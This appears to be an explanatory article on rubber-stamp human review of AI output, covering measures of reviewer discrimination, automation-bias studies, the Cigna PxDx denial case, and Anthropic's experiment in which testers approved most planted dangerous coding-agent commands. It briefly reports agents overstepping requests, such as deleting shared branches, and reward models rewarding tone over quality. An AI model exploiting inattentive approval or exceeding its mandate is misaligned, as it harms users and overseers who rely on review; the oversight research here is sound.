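# Rubber-stamp review: how hollow human approval creates false oversight and corrupts training labels

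## What rubber-stamp review is and how to recognise it

Rubber-stamp review is a failure of human oversight in which a person nominally checks an artificial intelligence (AI) system's output but approves almost all of it, good or bad. The output may be a medical recommendation, a command proposed by a coding program, or a suggested label for a photograph. The record shows that a human approved the output, so later readers will usually assume that someone checked it.

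Rubber-stamp review makes a system look supervised when it is not. It can also corrupt the data used to train later AI models, because developers sometimes store approvals as human feedback.

The first harm, false oversight, has several names. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of an illusion of human control, which arises when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls it "fictional human oversight". *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes how it develops in an overloaded institution, where reviewers keep approving and report the same throughput as before, so the institution appears from outside to function. Recognising false oversight in practice, however, requires a quantitative definition.

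### The test and the four measures

A review is a rubber stamp if the reviewer would have approved the output even if it had been bad. Suppose a clerk approves an AI-drafted letter that states the correct sum. The approval is evidence that the letter is right only if the clerk would have sent back a letter with the wrong sum.

Rubber-stamp review is human review in which the chance of approval hardly depends on whether the output is good or bad. Nobody can tell from a single approval whether it depended on the output's quality, but one can estimate this over many reviews by comparing how often the same reviewer approves good and bad outputs. The estimate needs only four counts: good outputs approved, good outputs rejected, bad outputs approved and bad outputs rejected.

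| | Good output | Bad output |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approves | a | b |
| Reviewer rejects | c | d |

The approval rate is the share of all outputs that the reviewer approves, (a + b) / (a + b + c + d). The catch rate is the share of bad outputs that the reviewer rejects, d / (b + d). The false rejection rate is the share of good outputs that the reviewer rejects, c / (a + c). Discrimination, or J, is the catch rate minus the false rejection rate. A perfect reviewer has a J of 1. At a J of zero the reviewer rejects bad outputs no more often than good ones, and the approved pile contains the same proportion of bad outputs as the pile that came in. (A reviewer who tossed a coin would also score zero. The usual case is the cheaper one, where nearly everything passes.)

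The approval rate is the easiest of these measures to collect, but it can't show on its own whether a reviewer is rubber-stamping.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs among the 1,000 | 30 | 100 |
| Bad outputs rejected | 30 | 13 |
| Good outputs rejected | 0 | 17 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 13% |
| False rejection rate | 0% | 1.9% |
| J | 1.00 | 0.11 |

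The first reviewer makes no mistakes. The second approves 87 bad outputs, and most of the outputs they reject are good. The approval rate can't distinguish the two reviewers. Let p be the share of outputs that are bad and f the false rejection rate. Rejections come from both columns of the table, so the rejection rate is p × catch rate + (1 − p) × f. This simplifies to f + p × J, where J is the catch rate minus f. The result is 3% for both reviewers, and that figure alone isn't enough to work out p, f and J.

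*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the same point about AI advice. If an AI system is right two thirds of the time and people follow its advice two thirds of the time, their joint accuracy can range from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which third they override.

The algebra also applies to trends. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether users disagree with an AI agent less over time, which could be a sign of growing acquiescence. This is worth tracking, but a falling rejection rate has at least two explanations. The reviewer may have stopped looking, or the agent may have improved, making p smaller. The same ambiguity arises with Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a 97% approval rate for permission prompts but acknowledges that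 most of the prompts are probably harmless. The stronger evidence is an experiment in which testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

J measures how much a reviewer's verdicts depend on quality, but it doesn't separate the ability to detect errors from the readiness to report them. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) takes this distinction from signal detection theory, the study of how people pick out a signal from noise. A third reviewer might see faults fairly well but reject only when almost certain, perhaps because every rejection means an argument with a manager. Given 100 bad outputs and 900 good ones, this reviewer might reject 14 of the bad and one of the good. J is then about 0.14, hardly better than the second reviewer's, although 14 of the 15 rejections are correct.

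### Automation bias and other neighbours

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. It is one cause of rubber-stamp review, but either can occur without the other. For example, a reviewer with a hundred files and ten minutes may approve them all without having any opinion of the system.

By contrast, participants in a medical study often overrode wrong recommendations. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 physicians, over a third of them final-year students, classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system that grew steadily worse. In the last block of ten recordings, every recommendation was wrong, but the participants still classified 58% correctly. Because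 there were only two possible answers, this means they overrode the system 58% of the time, whereas approving every recommendation would have produced no correct answers. The recommendations still influenced them. Half the participants had to judge each recording before seeing the recommendation, and in the later blocks their final answers were less accurate than their initial ones.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis guided by over 100 experts, finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. It notes that evidence for tasks involving generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. The effect extends to everyday writing, where one study found that people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their opinions towards those the model suggested. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people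 corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

The evidence is less clear for professionals doing their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all had domain experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs, whereas five of the nine relied on online crowdworkers with no stake in the answer. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced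 readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers did better, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Anchoring is the pull of a first suggestion on a later judgment, even when the reviewer reads the material. Researchers often measure it by the weight of advice, (F − I) / (A − I), where I is a person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate. If a pathologist puts the share of tumour cells in an image at 40%, the AI proposes 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) gave this task to 28 pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* and found that the AI's figure had nearly as much influence on the final estimate as the expert's own earlier one. They treat anchoring as a facet of automation bias, but keeping it separate makes rubber-stamping easier to recognise, because an anchored reviewer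 still responds to the evidence. If the pathologist's initial estimate had been 20%, the same weight would have given a final estimate of 40%, whereas a reviewer who rubber-stamped the AI's figure would have answered 60% in both cases.

Some reviewers do look at the output but lack the knowledge to judge it. In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), online workers checked emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. They corrected 82% of the garbled numbers but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. The same person can therefore catch most errors of one kind and come close to rubber-stamping another, so anyone reporting a catch rate should say which errors it covers.

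The verdicts of an ignorant reviewer and an inattentive one can look identical, with J near zero for both, but the two problems need different remedies. Gaube and colleagues split successful monitoring into having the right information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. More time per file will not help someone who cannot interpret the information correctly. Authority also matters, because a reviewer may spot a fault and approve the output anyway. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that operators may leave a system's output alone because they fear the consequences if they override it and the system later proves right.

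Rubber-stamping is hardest to distinguish from reasonable trust in a reliable system. Someone who accepts every result from a pocket calculator has a J of zero but is behaving sensibly. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes two standards for appropriate reliance. Under the outcome-graded standard, reliance is appropriate only if the person accepts correct recommendations and rejects incorrect ones. Under the strategy-graded standard, reliance is appropriate whenever the system can be expected to do better than the person would, so approving everything may be the right policy.

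That policy becomes a problem when somebody records it as a check. The case for trusting the calculator rests on its track record, and the user's approvals add nothing to it. An organisation with good grounds to trust a system can state them and drop the reviewer. If it keeps the reviewer and cites the approvals as a second, independent safeguard, that claim is false. Reasonable trust also has to change when the grounds for it change, and people may be poor at this. In the heart-sound study, only six of the 48 participants reported, without a prompt, that the system had become less reliable.

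### A reviewer who reads everything and never finds a fault

A reviewer who reads every output in full and rejects none in a year has an approval rate of 100%. If some of the outputs were bad, she missed them all, and her catch rate and J are both zero. If none were bad, her catch rate is undefined because its denominator is zero. Her record of approvals looks the same in both cases, and it would match the record of a colleague who approved everything without opening a document.

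The counterfactual test still applies to her, but her past verdicts can't show whether she passes it, so somebody has to give her bad outputs to review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends inserting known-bad outputs into the approval stream and measuring whether the human overseers catch them. Suppose her employer plants ten such errors. If she rejects nine, she was a real check all along and happened to be working with a good system. If she approves all ten, her catch rate is probably low, since a reviewer who catches 26% of bad outputs would miss ten in a row less than one time in twenty.

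In that second case, her work counts as rubber-stamp review for the kind of errors her employer planted, however carefully she reads. This may seem unfair to a conscientious reviewer, because the definition concerns what an approval is worth to the people who rely on it, and her diligence makes no difference to them if a bad output would have passed anyway.

### How approvals become training material

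An approval can also be used after the decision is made. Many AI models learn from labels, which are recorded judgments of examples, such as "approved" or "rejected". Beck and colleagues note that the datasets people and AI systems produce together today go on to train the next systems. Not every developer keeps users' verdicts for this purpose, but those that are kept can reach a new model by two main routes.

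The simpler route is fine-tuning on accepted outputs. Fine-tuning continues an existing model's training on a smaller, selected set of examples, which makes the model more likely to produce text like them. If the developer selects the outputs that reviewers accepted, review acts as a filter on the training set. Review with a J of zero doesn't separate good outputs from bad ones, and even the second reviewer above would let 87 bad outputs into the set.

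The other route uses a reward model, a separate model trained to predict human verdicts. Developers give it outputs with their recorded verdicts, or pairs of outputs marked to show which one a person preferred, and adjust it until it scores the approved or preferred outputs higher. The main model then generates answers, the reward model scores them in place of human reviewers, and reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and score, shifts the main model towards answers that score well. A limited number of human verdicts can thus guide training on a far larger number of answers that no person ever sees.

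A reward model learns to predict approval, which reflects quality only as well as the reviewer judges it. Suppose reviewers approve 97% of good outputs and 97% of bad ones, and nothing else affects their verdicts. The most accurate prediction is then 97% for every output, so training on the scores doesn't steer the main model towards good outputs. If the verdicts depend on something other than quality, such as a confident tone or tidy formatting, the reward model will learn to score that feature, and reinforcement learning will make the main model produce more of it.

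## Doctors who signed computer-selected insurance denials: the Cigna case

False oversight can do harm even when the approvals aren't used to train a model. Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, has for years used software to select medical claims to deny, and company doctors then sign the denials. In March 2023, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal records that the doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputes the account, and a lawsuit over the practice is ongoing.

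Cigna's system, called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares billing codes with a list and uses no machine learning. The case is still relevant to the review of AI output because a person is supposed to check an automated decision.

### How PxDx worked

A US health insurer can refuse to pay for a treatment it considers medically unnecessary, but many states require a company doctor to review the claim first. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect this doctor to examine the patient's records, consult the coverage policy and use medical expertise. Typically a nurse screened the claim before the doctor saw it. Former executives said that processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, which was more than the price of a cheap test.

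Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna recruited in 2010 to find savings, led the team that removed this cost. The team listed tests and procedures, each with the diagnoses for which Cigna would accept it. When a doctor's office billed for one of these, the software compared the diagnosis code on the bill with the list. If the code matched, Cigna paid automatically. Otherwise, the software marked the claim for denial and passed it to a medical director, a doctor employed to review claims. The directors signed these denials electronically in batches, and each patient received a letter refusing payment on medical grounds.

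The two sides disagree about what the directors saw. Former employees told ProPublica that directors saw no patient records, and two former Cigna doctors said the claims lacked basic information such as race and gender. One doctor described clicking through 50 denials in ten seconds. Muney said that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx cases. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarises its case, Cigna says that directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and could then approve the denial if they agreed. Cigna doesn't list the patient's medical records among the information they reviewed.

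The output under review here is a proposed denial, which the director approves by signing. The output is bad if Cigna should have paid the claim. Suppose a bill for a vitamin D test carries only a code for bone pain, but the patient's chart records a condition that would justify the test. A director who sees only the bill and the policy will find that the software applied the list correctly. Without the chart, even a careful director cannot tell this denial from a sound one.

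The internal spreadsheet listed how many denials each director issued but not how many proposed denials they refused to sign, so it can't be used to calculate an approval rate, let alone a catch rate. The evidence that review was hollow comes from the workflow and the time available.

### How long a real review would have taken

Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had handled. ProPublica reported that one director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Another handled more than 80,000 denials in the same period, and a third denied more than 63,000 in two months early that year.

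January and February 2022 contained about 40 working days, or 320 hours at eight hours a day. If the director with 121,000 denials had spent all of that time on them, she would have had about 9.5 seconds for each. This limit doesn't depend on the disputed average of 1.2 seconds or on how long a proper review takes.

For real review, the table uses assumed times of one minute, perhaps enough to compare the codes with the policy, and five minutes, enough for a short look at a patient's record.

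| | All reported denials | One director |
|---|---|---|
| Denials in two months | 300,000 | 121,000 |
| Time at 1.2 seconds each | 100 hours | 40 hours |
| Time at one minute each | 5,000 hours | 2,017 hours |
| Full-time doctors needed at one minute | 16 | 6 |
| Time at five minutes each | 25,000 hours | 10,083 hours |
| Full-time doctors needed at five minutes | 78 | 32 |

The workload therefore made real review impossible, even for a careful director. Training this director to resist automation bias would have changed little, since nobody can read a patient's file in 9.5 seconds. Even with more time, the director would have needed access to the records. Habituation, the decline in attention over a long run of similar approvals, could only have worsened the problem.

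Much of the saving depended on not reviewing each rejection manually. Muney told ProPublica that doing so would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more medical directors. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve-damage test without looking at the file. According to a company presentation from that year, adding the test to the PxDx list would let Cigna refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million in medical costs. Cigna acknowledged in the presentation that the denials would create "a negative customer experience", but it added the test.

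Before the change, Cigna had paid these claims without review. It then began refusing them with a doctor's signature, though by the former employees' account the doctors hadn't reviewed them. Patients who received these refusals had reason to think a doctor had considered their cases.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna Healthcare, the group's insurance business, published a defence of PxDx. It says the system exists to speed up payment for common, relatively low-cost services and covers only about 50 of them, such as dermabrasion, chemical peels and vitamin D tests. Each is medically necessary only for certain diagnoses. For example, more than 200 diagnosis codes justify a vitamin D test, and Cigna pays automatically when the bill lists one of them. The company says the software only sorts codes and uses no algorithms, AI or machine learning.

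Cigna also argues that denials do little harm. It says the review happens after treatment, so no patient goes without care. A doctor's office can appeal a denied claim, or resubmit it with an updated diagnosis code and be paid automatically. Most patients pay nothing extra, according to Cigna, because providers in its network shouldn't bill them for the refused amount. The company also says that savings go to the employers and other clients that fund the plans, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. In a press release, Cigna Healthcare (2023) blamed "media misrepresentations" for the confusion.

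Cigna says it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. These figures are compatible with ProPublica's if the 300,000 denials were 6% of about five million claims checked in two months. The 94% matched the list and needed no doctor's signature, so that figure doesn't measure how carefully the directors reviewed the other 6%, or how many of those denials were wrong.

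The company also argues that PxDx largely follows the practice of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs the main public insurance programmes. When a bill lacks an appropriate diagnosis code, the agency denies it administratively, without offering the physician a discussion with another doctor. Cigna says its process is more generous because medical directors review mismatches and are available to discuss them. ProPublica, however, says the public system blocks wrongly coded claims but doesn't reject them on medical grounds.

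The comparison weakens Cigna's defence because an administrative denial doesn't purport to be a doctor's judgment. If the list is as reliable as Cigna says, the company could defend it on its merits, without the doctor's signature. Cigna (2024) made part of that case in its motion to dismiss the lawsuit, arguing that PxDx cheaply identified claims it "had a right to deny". If correct, that would show that the denials were justified, but not that a doctor had made the decision, which is what the lawsuit is about.

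### What the court has and has not decided

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. Their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that Cigna promised that a medical director would make decisions, but that its directors took no real part in reviewing claims. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Cigna hit with class action alleging it used an algorithm to reject claims*, Cigna responded to the original suit by saying it couldn't confirm that PxDx had affected the plaintiffs.

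The main ruling is the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge decides whether the complaint's factual allegations, if true, would support a legal claim. Most of what the judge writes at this stage is therefore not a finding about what happened.

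The judge resolved one factual question in Cigna's favour. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that no such letters existed for three of the six plaintiffs. Those three offered no contrary evidence, so the judge found no genuine dispute that their insurance claims had never gone through PxDx. He also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits, because none had identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

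Cigna argued that it had complied with the plan because doctors used the system. The judge disagreed, holding that a plan that reserves decisions on medical necessity to a medical director doesn't let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He interpreted the plan only for the purposes of the motion, and the plaintiffs must still prove that Cigna's directors only pushed the button. The judge also wrote that the doctors allegedly couldn't even oversee the algorithm, since they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, according to the complaint.

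The ruling allowed three plaintiffs to pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to follow the plan, and two to pursue a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law. Both claims concern how Cigna made its decisions, so the plaintiffs could win without showing how many denials were medically wrong.

In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary but denied that the system is an "algorithm". In the joint scheduling report, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said the evidence would show this, but gave no other figure there.

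By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) records that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and that the parties were coordinating witness interviews with a similar case in Connecticut. The schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027, and no trial has yet tested the central allegations. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them represent 3 million members.

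### What appeals reveal about errors

Even if many PxDx denials were wrong, appeals might expose few of them, because few patients appeal. Cigna's lawyers say that directors can and would overturn a denial when an appeal supplies evidence of medical necessity. But Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, according to a document seen by ProPublica. Rogin, in a report for PBS News Hour, cited federal data showing that customers appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials by health insurers in 2021.

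A low appeal rate is poor evidence that the denials were right. Former Cigna executives told ProPublica that many patients will pay a bill of a few hundred dollars to avoid the trouble of appealing. Patients whose providers don't bill them have little reason to appeal.

A high reversal rate would be hard to interpret too, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Suppose patients appeal 5% of denials and win 80% of those appeals, a hypothetical figure. If every appeal is decided correctly, appeals have exposed errors in 4% of all denials. The 95% that nobody appealed could all be right or all be wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 4% to 99%.

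Decisions on internal appeals can also be wrong, so counting only those appeals can record a wrong denial as correct. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received a $350 bill after Cigna refused to pay for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no previously documented deficiency, although a deficiency is difficult to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

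In the trade press, RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* criticised the choice of case, though it expressed little doubt that Cigna and every other insurer deny some claims they should pay. Some reversals are also weak evidence that the reviewer made a mistake. If a doctor's office corrects a wrong diagnosis code and Cigna then pays, the director who signed the denial may have had no error to find.

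Independent doctors could better estimate the error rate among signed denials by reviewing a random sample, appealed or not, with the full medical records. Calculating the directors' catch rate would also require the number of wrong denials they had stopped.

### State laws that require a clinician's decision

Section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code, which predates the current wave of AI laws, allows only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues to deny a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. The state's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, explicitly bars AI and other software from making these denials. A qualified clinician must make the decision and consider the patient's individual circumstances.

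Other rules concern the quality of the review. California regulations require a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims, and a former state insurance commissioner told ProPublica it was hard to imagine that a review lasting a few seconds would comply. For employers' group plans, Maryland requires insurers' doctors to be objective and flexible in evaluating each case. The state's insurance regulator said doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty meeting that requirement.

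Cigna argued that federal law, which overrides many state rules on employee benefit plans, blocked the plaintiffs' state claim. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed, holding that section 1367.01(e), the older California rule, falls under an exception for laws that regulate insurance. Patients can therefore use that rule to challenge a doctor's nominal signature, at least at this stage of the case.

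There is much less evidence that such laws change what reviewers do. The judge reasoned that requiring clinician review would probably lead insurers to pay more claims, but he relied on the plaintiffs' allegations and had no before-and-after data. The denials in the lawsuit predate Senate Bill 1120, so the case can't show whether doctors have spent longer on claims since the law took effect.

A law can specify who must decide and still let the insurer set that person's workload. Regulators could check the workload without opening patient files by asking how many denials each doctor signed and how many hours the doctor spent reviewing them. For the director with 121,000 denials, dividing the hours by the denials would have shown that she couldn't have read the files.

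## Approving a coding agent's commands: the Claude Code experiment

Cigna's medical directors had seconds for each case and, by former employees' accounts, no patient records. A developer supervising a coding agent can usually review more carefully, because the proposed command is on the screen and the agent waits for an answer. But users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve nearly every command. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment testing whether people supervising a coding agent would stop a dangerous command.

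### What a permission prompt asks of the user

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can edit files and run programs on the user's computer as well as write code. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code at launch could read files freely but had to ask the user before changing a file, running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) or using the network. Each request appears as a permission prompt, which shows the proposed action and lets the user allow or refuse it. A user may see dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day.

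The user has to work out what the command would do and whether they asked for it, and the command's text may not make either clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 user reports, gives the example of a short, routine-looking command that runs a setup script. Anyone who approves it authorises whatever code the script contains. Sometimes the destination matters more than the command. Sending code to a public repository may be a leak, even when sending the same code to the team's private repository is normal work.

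It can be harder to judge what a user intended than what a command will do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a case, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Even someone who understood the command perfectly would have needed to know which branches the user meant.

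Anthropic considers this arrangement workable only because the average Claude Code user is a developer who can read shell commands. Few non-technical users could judge such commands, so for Claude Cowork, its product for general office work, Anthropic put the agent's code in a virtual machine that limits what it can reach.

### Why users reject plans but approve commands

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. The increase alone doesn't show that users had become less attentive.

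Neither figure covers commands that users had exempted from review. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

Claude Code can also set out its intended steps before it starts work, and the same users reject 39% of these plans, 13 times the rate for individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users look harder at plans. That is probably true, but attention isn't the only thing that affects the two rates. A plan can be harmless and still not be what the user wanted, and rejecting it is a natural way to get a better one. Once the user has approved a good plan, most of the commands that follow from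 it should be acceptable, so even a perfectly attentive user would reject a larger share of plans than of commands.

Other evidence suggests that developers mainly watch for agents heading in the wrong direction. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* says that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts and tend to want to judge the overall strategy. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they stepped in while an agent was working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A misunderstanding is easy to spot in a plan but rarely so in a single command.

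Developers who review code carefully don't reliably review commands carefully either. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Approving commands without close review is risky because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line listings of changes, were somewhat more careful about several kinds of sensitive action.

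Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavy users may hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but that doesn't seem to fully explain the gap, and the survey can't show what caused it.

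Reading every prompt also takes up the time that the agent is supposed to save. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permission requests in the follow-up survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These self-reports are probably too favourable, and they don't measure how many dangerous commands a careful reader would stop.

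### One dangerous command, 1,053 testers

To measure that directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, because only the text on the screen had changed.

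Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, a setting in which a classifier, a separate AI model, decides whether an action may go ahead. The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers caught six that the classifier allowed. Both caught 137 commands, and both missed 110.

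| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little as a second check. The classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped six of them, about 5%. Blocking every command that either the classifier or the testers rejected would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

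Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so their exact J is unknown. It can't have been higher than their catch rate, about 0.14, which means that as a group they came close to rubber-stamping.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is consistent with habituation and with the approval fatigue Anthropic saw in real users within weeks of Claude Code's launch. The company concedes that a feature meant to provide oversight "could arguably have the opposite effect" if users stop paying attention.

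However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall is a difference between testers who saw it early in a session and other testers who saw it later. Anthropic's article doesn't say how the researchers chose when to show the command. If they chose at random, the extra prompts are the most likely cause of the fall. Otherwise, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

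About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early in the session, so habituation within a session can't explain most of the misses. Some testers may have picked up the habit of approving prompts in previous work. Others may not have understood the command, or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. Giving people a break after every 50 prompts would at best bring the catch rate back to 17%.

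### How far the result applies to real work

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default. An outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions. But the article doesn't list the dangerous commands or include the number of different ones, so readers can't check whether they suited the classifier particularly well.

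The testers also had no code of their own at risk. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Developers might therefore catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands on their own systems. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Higher stakes also don't guarantee closer review. Wu and colleagues found that developers working on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

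Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment measures the group's catch rate but provides little information about any individual. A catch rate of 13.6% could mean that about one tester in seven reads every prompt, or that every tester reads about one prompt in seven. An employer could find the careful reviewers and give them the sensitive work in the first case, but in the second, no reviewer would be more careful than the others. Distinguishing between the two would require showing each tester several planted commands.

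No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment, but two independent studies are similar. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 participants had to approve or refuse every action. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction set by the user. Twenty of the volunteers saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action.

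| | Bad requests per person | Catch rate | False rejection rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1,053 testers | 1 in a whole session | 13.6% | not reported | at most 0.14 |
| Yan, 34 participants | 7 of 18 | 60% | 6% | 0.54 |
| Hossain and colleagues, 20 participants | 6 of 12 | 45% | 8% | 0.37 |

Both groups did much better than Anthropic's testers, though they still approved 40% to 55% of the bad requests. The tasks and the people differed, so the results don't contradict Anthropic's. One likely reason for the gap is the prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss things that rarely appear. Dangerous commands are presumably rare in everyday coding, so Anthropic's single planted command is the more realistic test in that respect. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the main risk when violations are rare.

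The definition of a bad request also differed. Yan's bad requests included buying travel insurance for $12 and phoning the airport to confirm a flight, and 30 of the 34 participants approved the phone call. Some may have overlooked that nobody had asked for the call, but others may have thought it a good idea, so approving it is easier to defend than approving a clearly dangerous command.

### Harm in real sessions

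Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real use. From May to June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on.

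At a severity of 7 or more, 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurred across all sessions. Suppose users ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety pipeline flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 3,000 of the auto mode ones. Anthropic's percentages would then give 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions, making auto mode slightly worse. These flagging rates are invented, and Anthropic doesn't publish the real ones. The real rates could differ between the modes because auto mode sessions tend to run longer, or because the pipeline might still flag actions that the classifier blocks.

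Users also chose their own mode. People who turned on auto mode may have had different skills or given the agent different tasks, so even a comparison of all sessions would not isolate the classifier's effect. The production data are consistent with the experiment, but on their own they are weak evidence that auto mode prevents harm.

### The case for fewer human decisions

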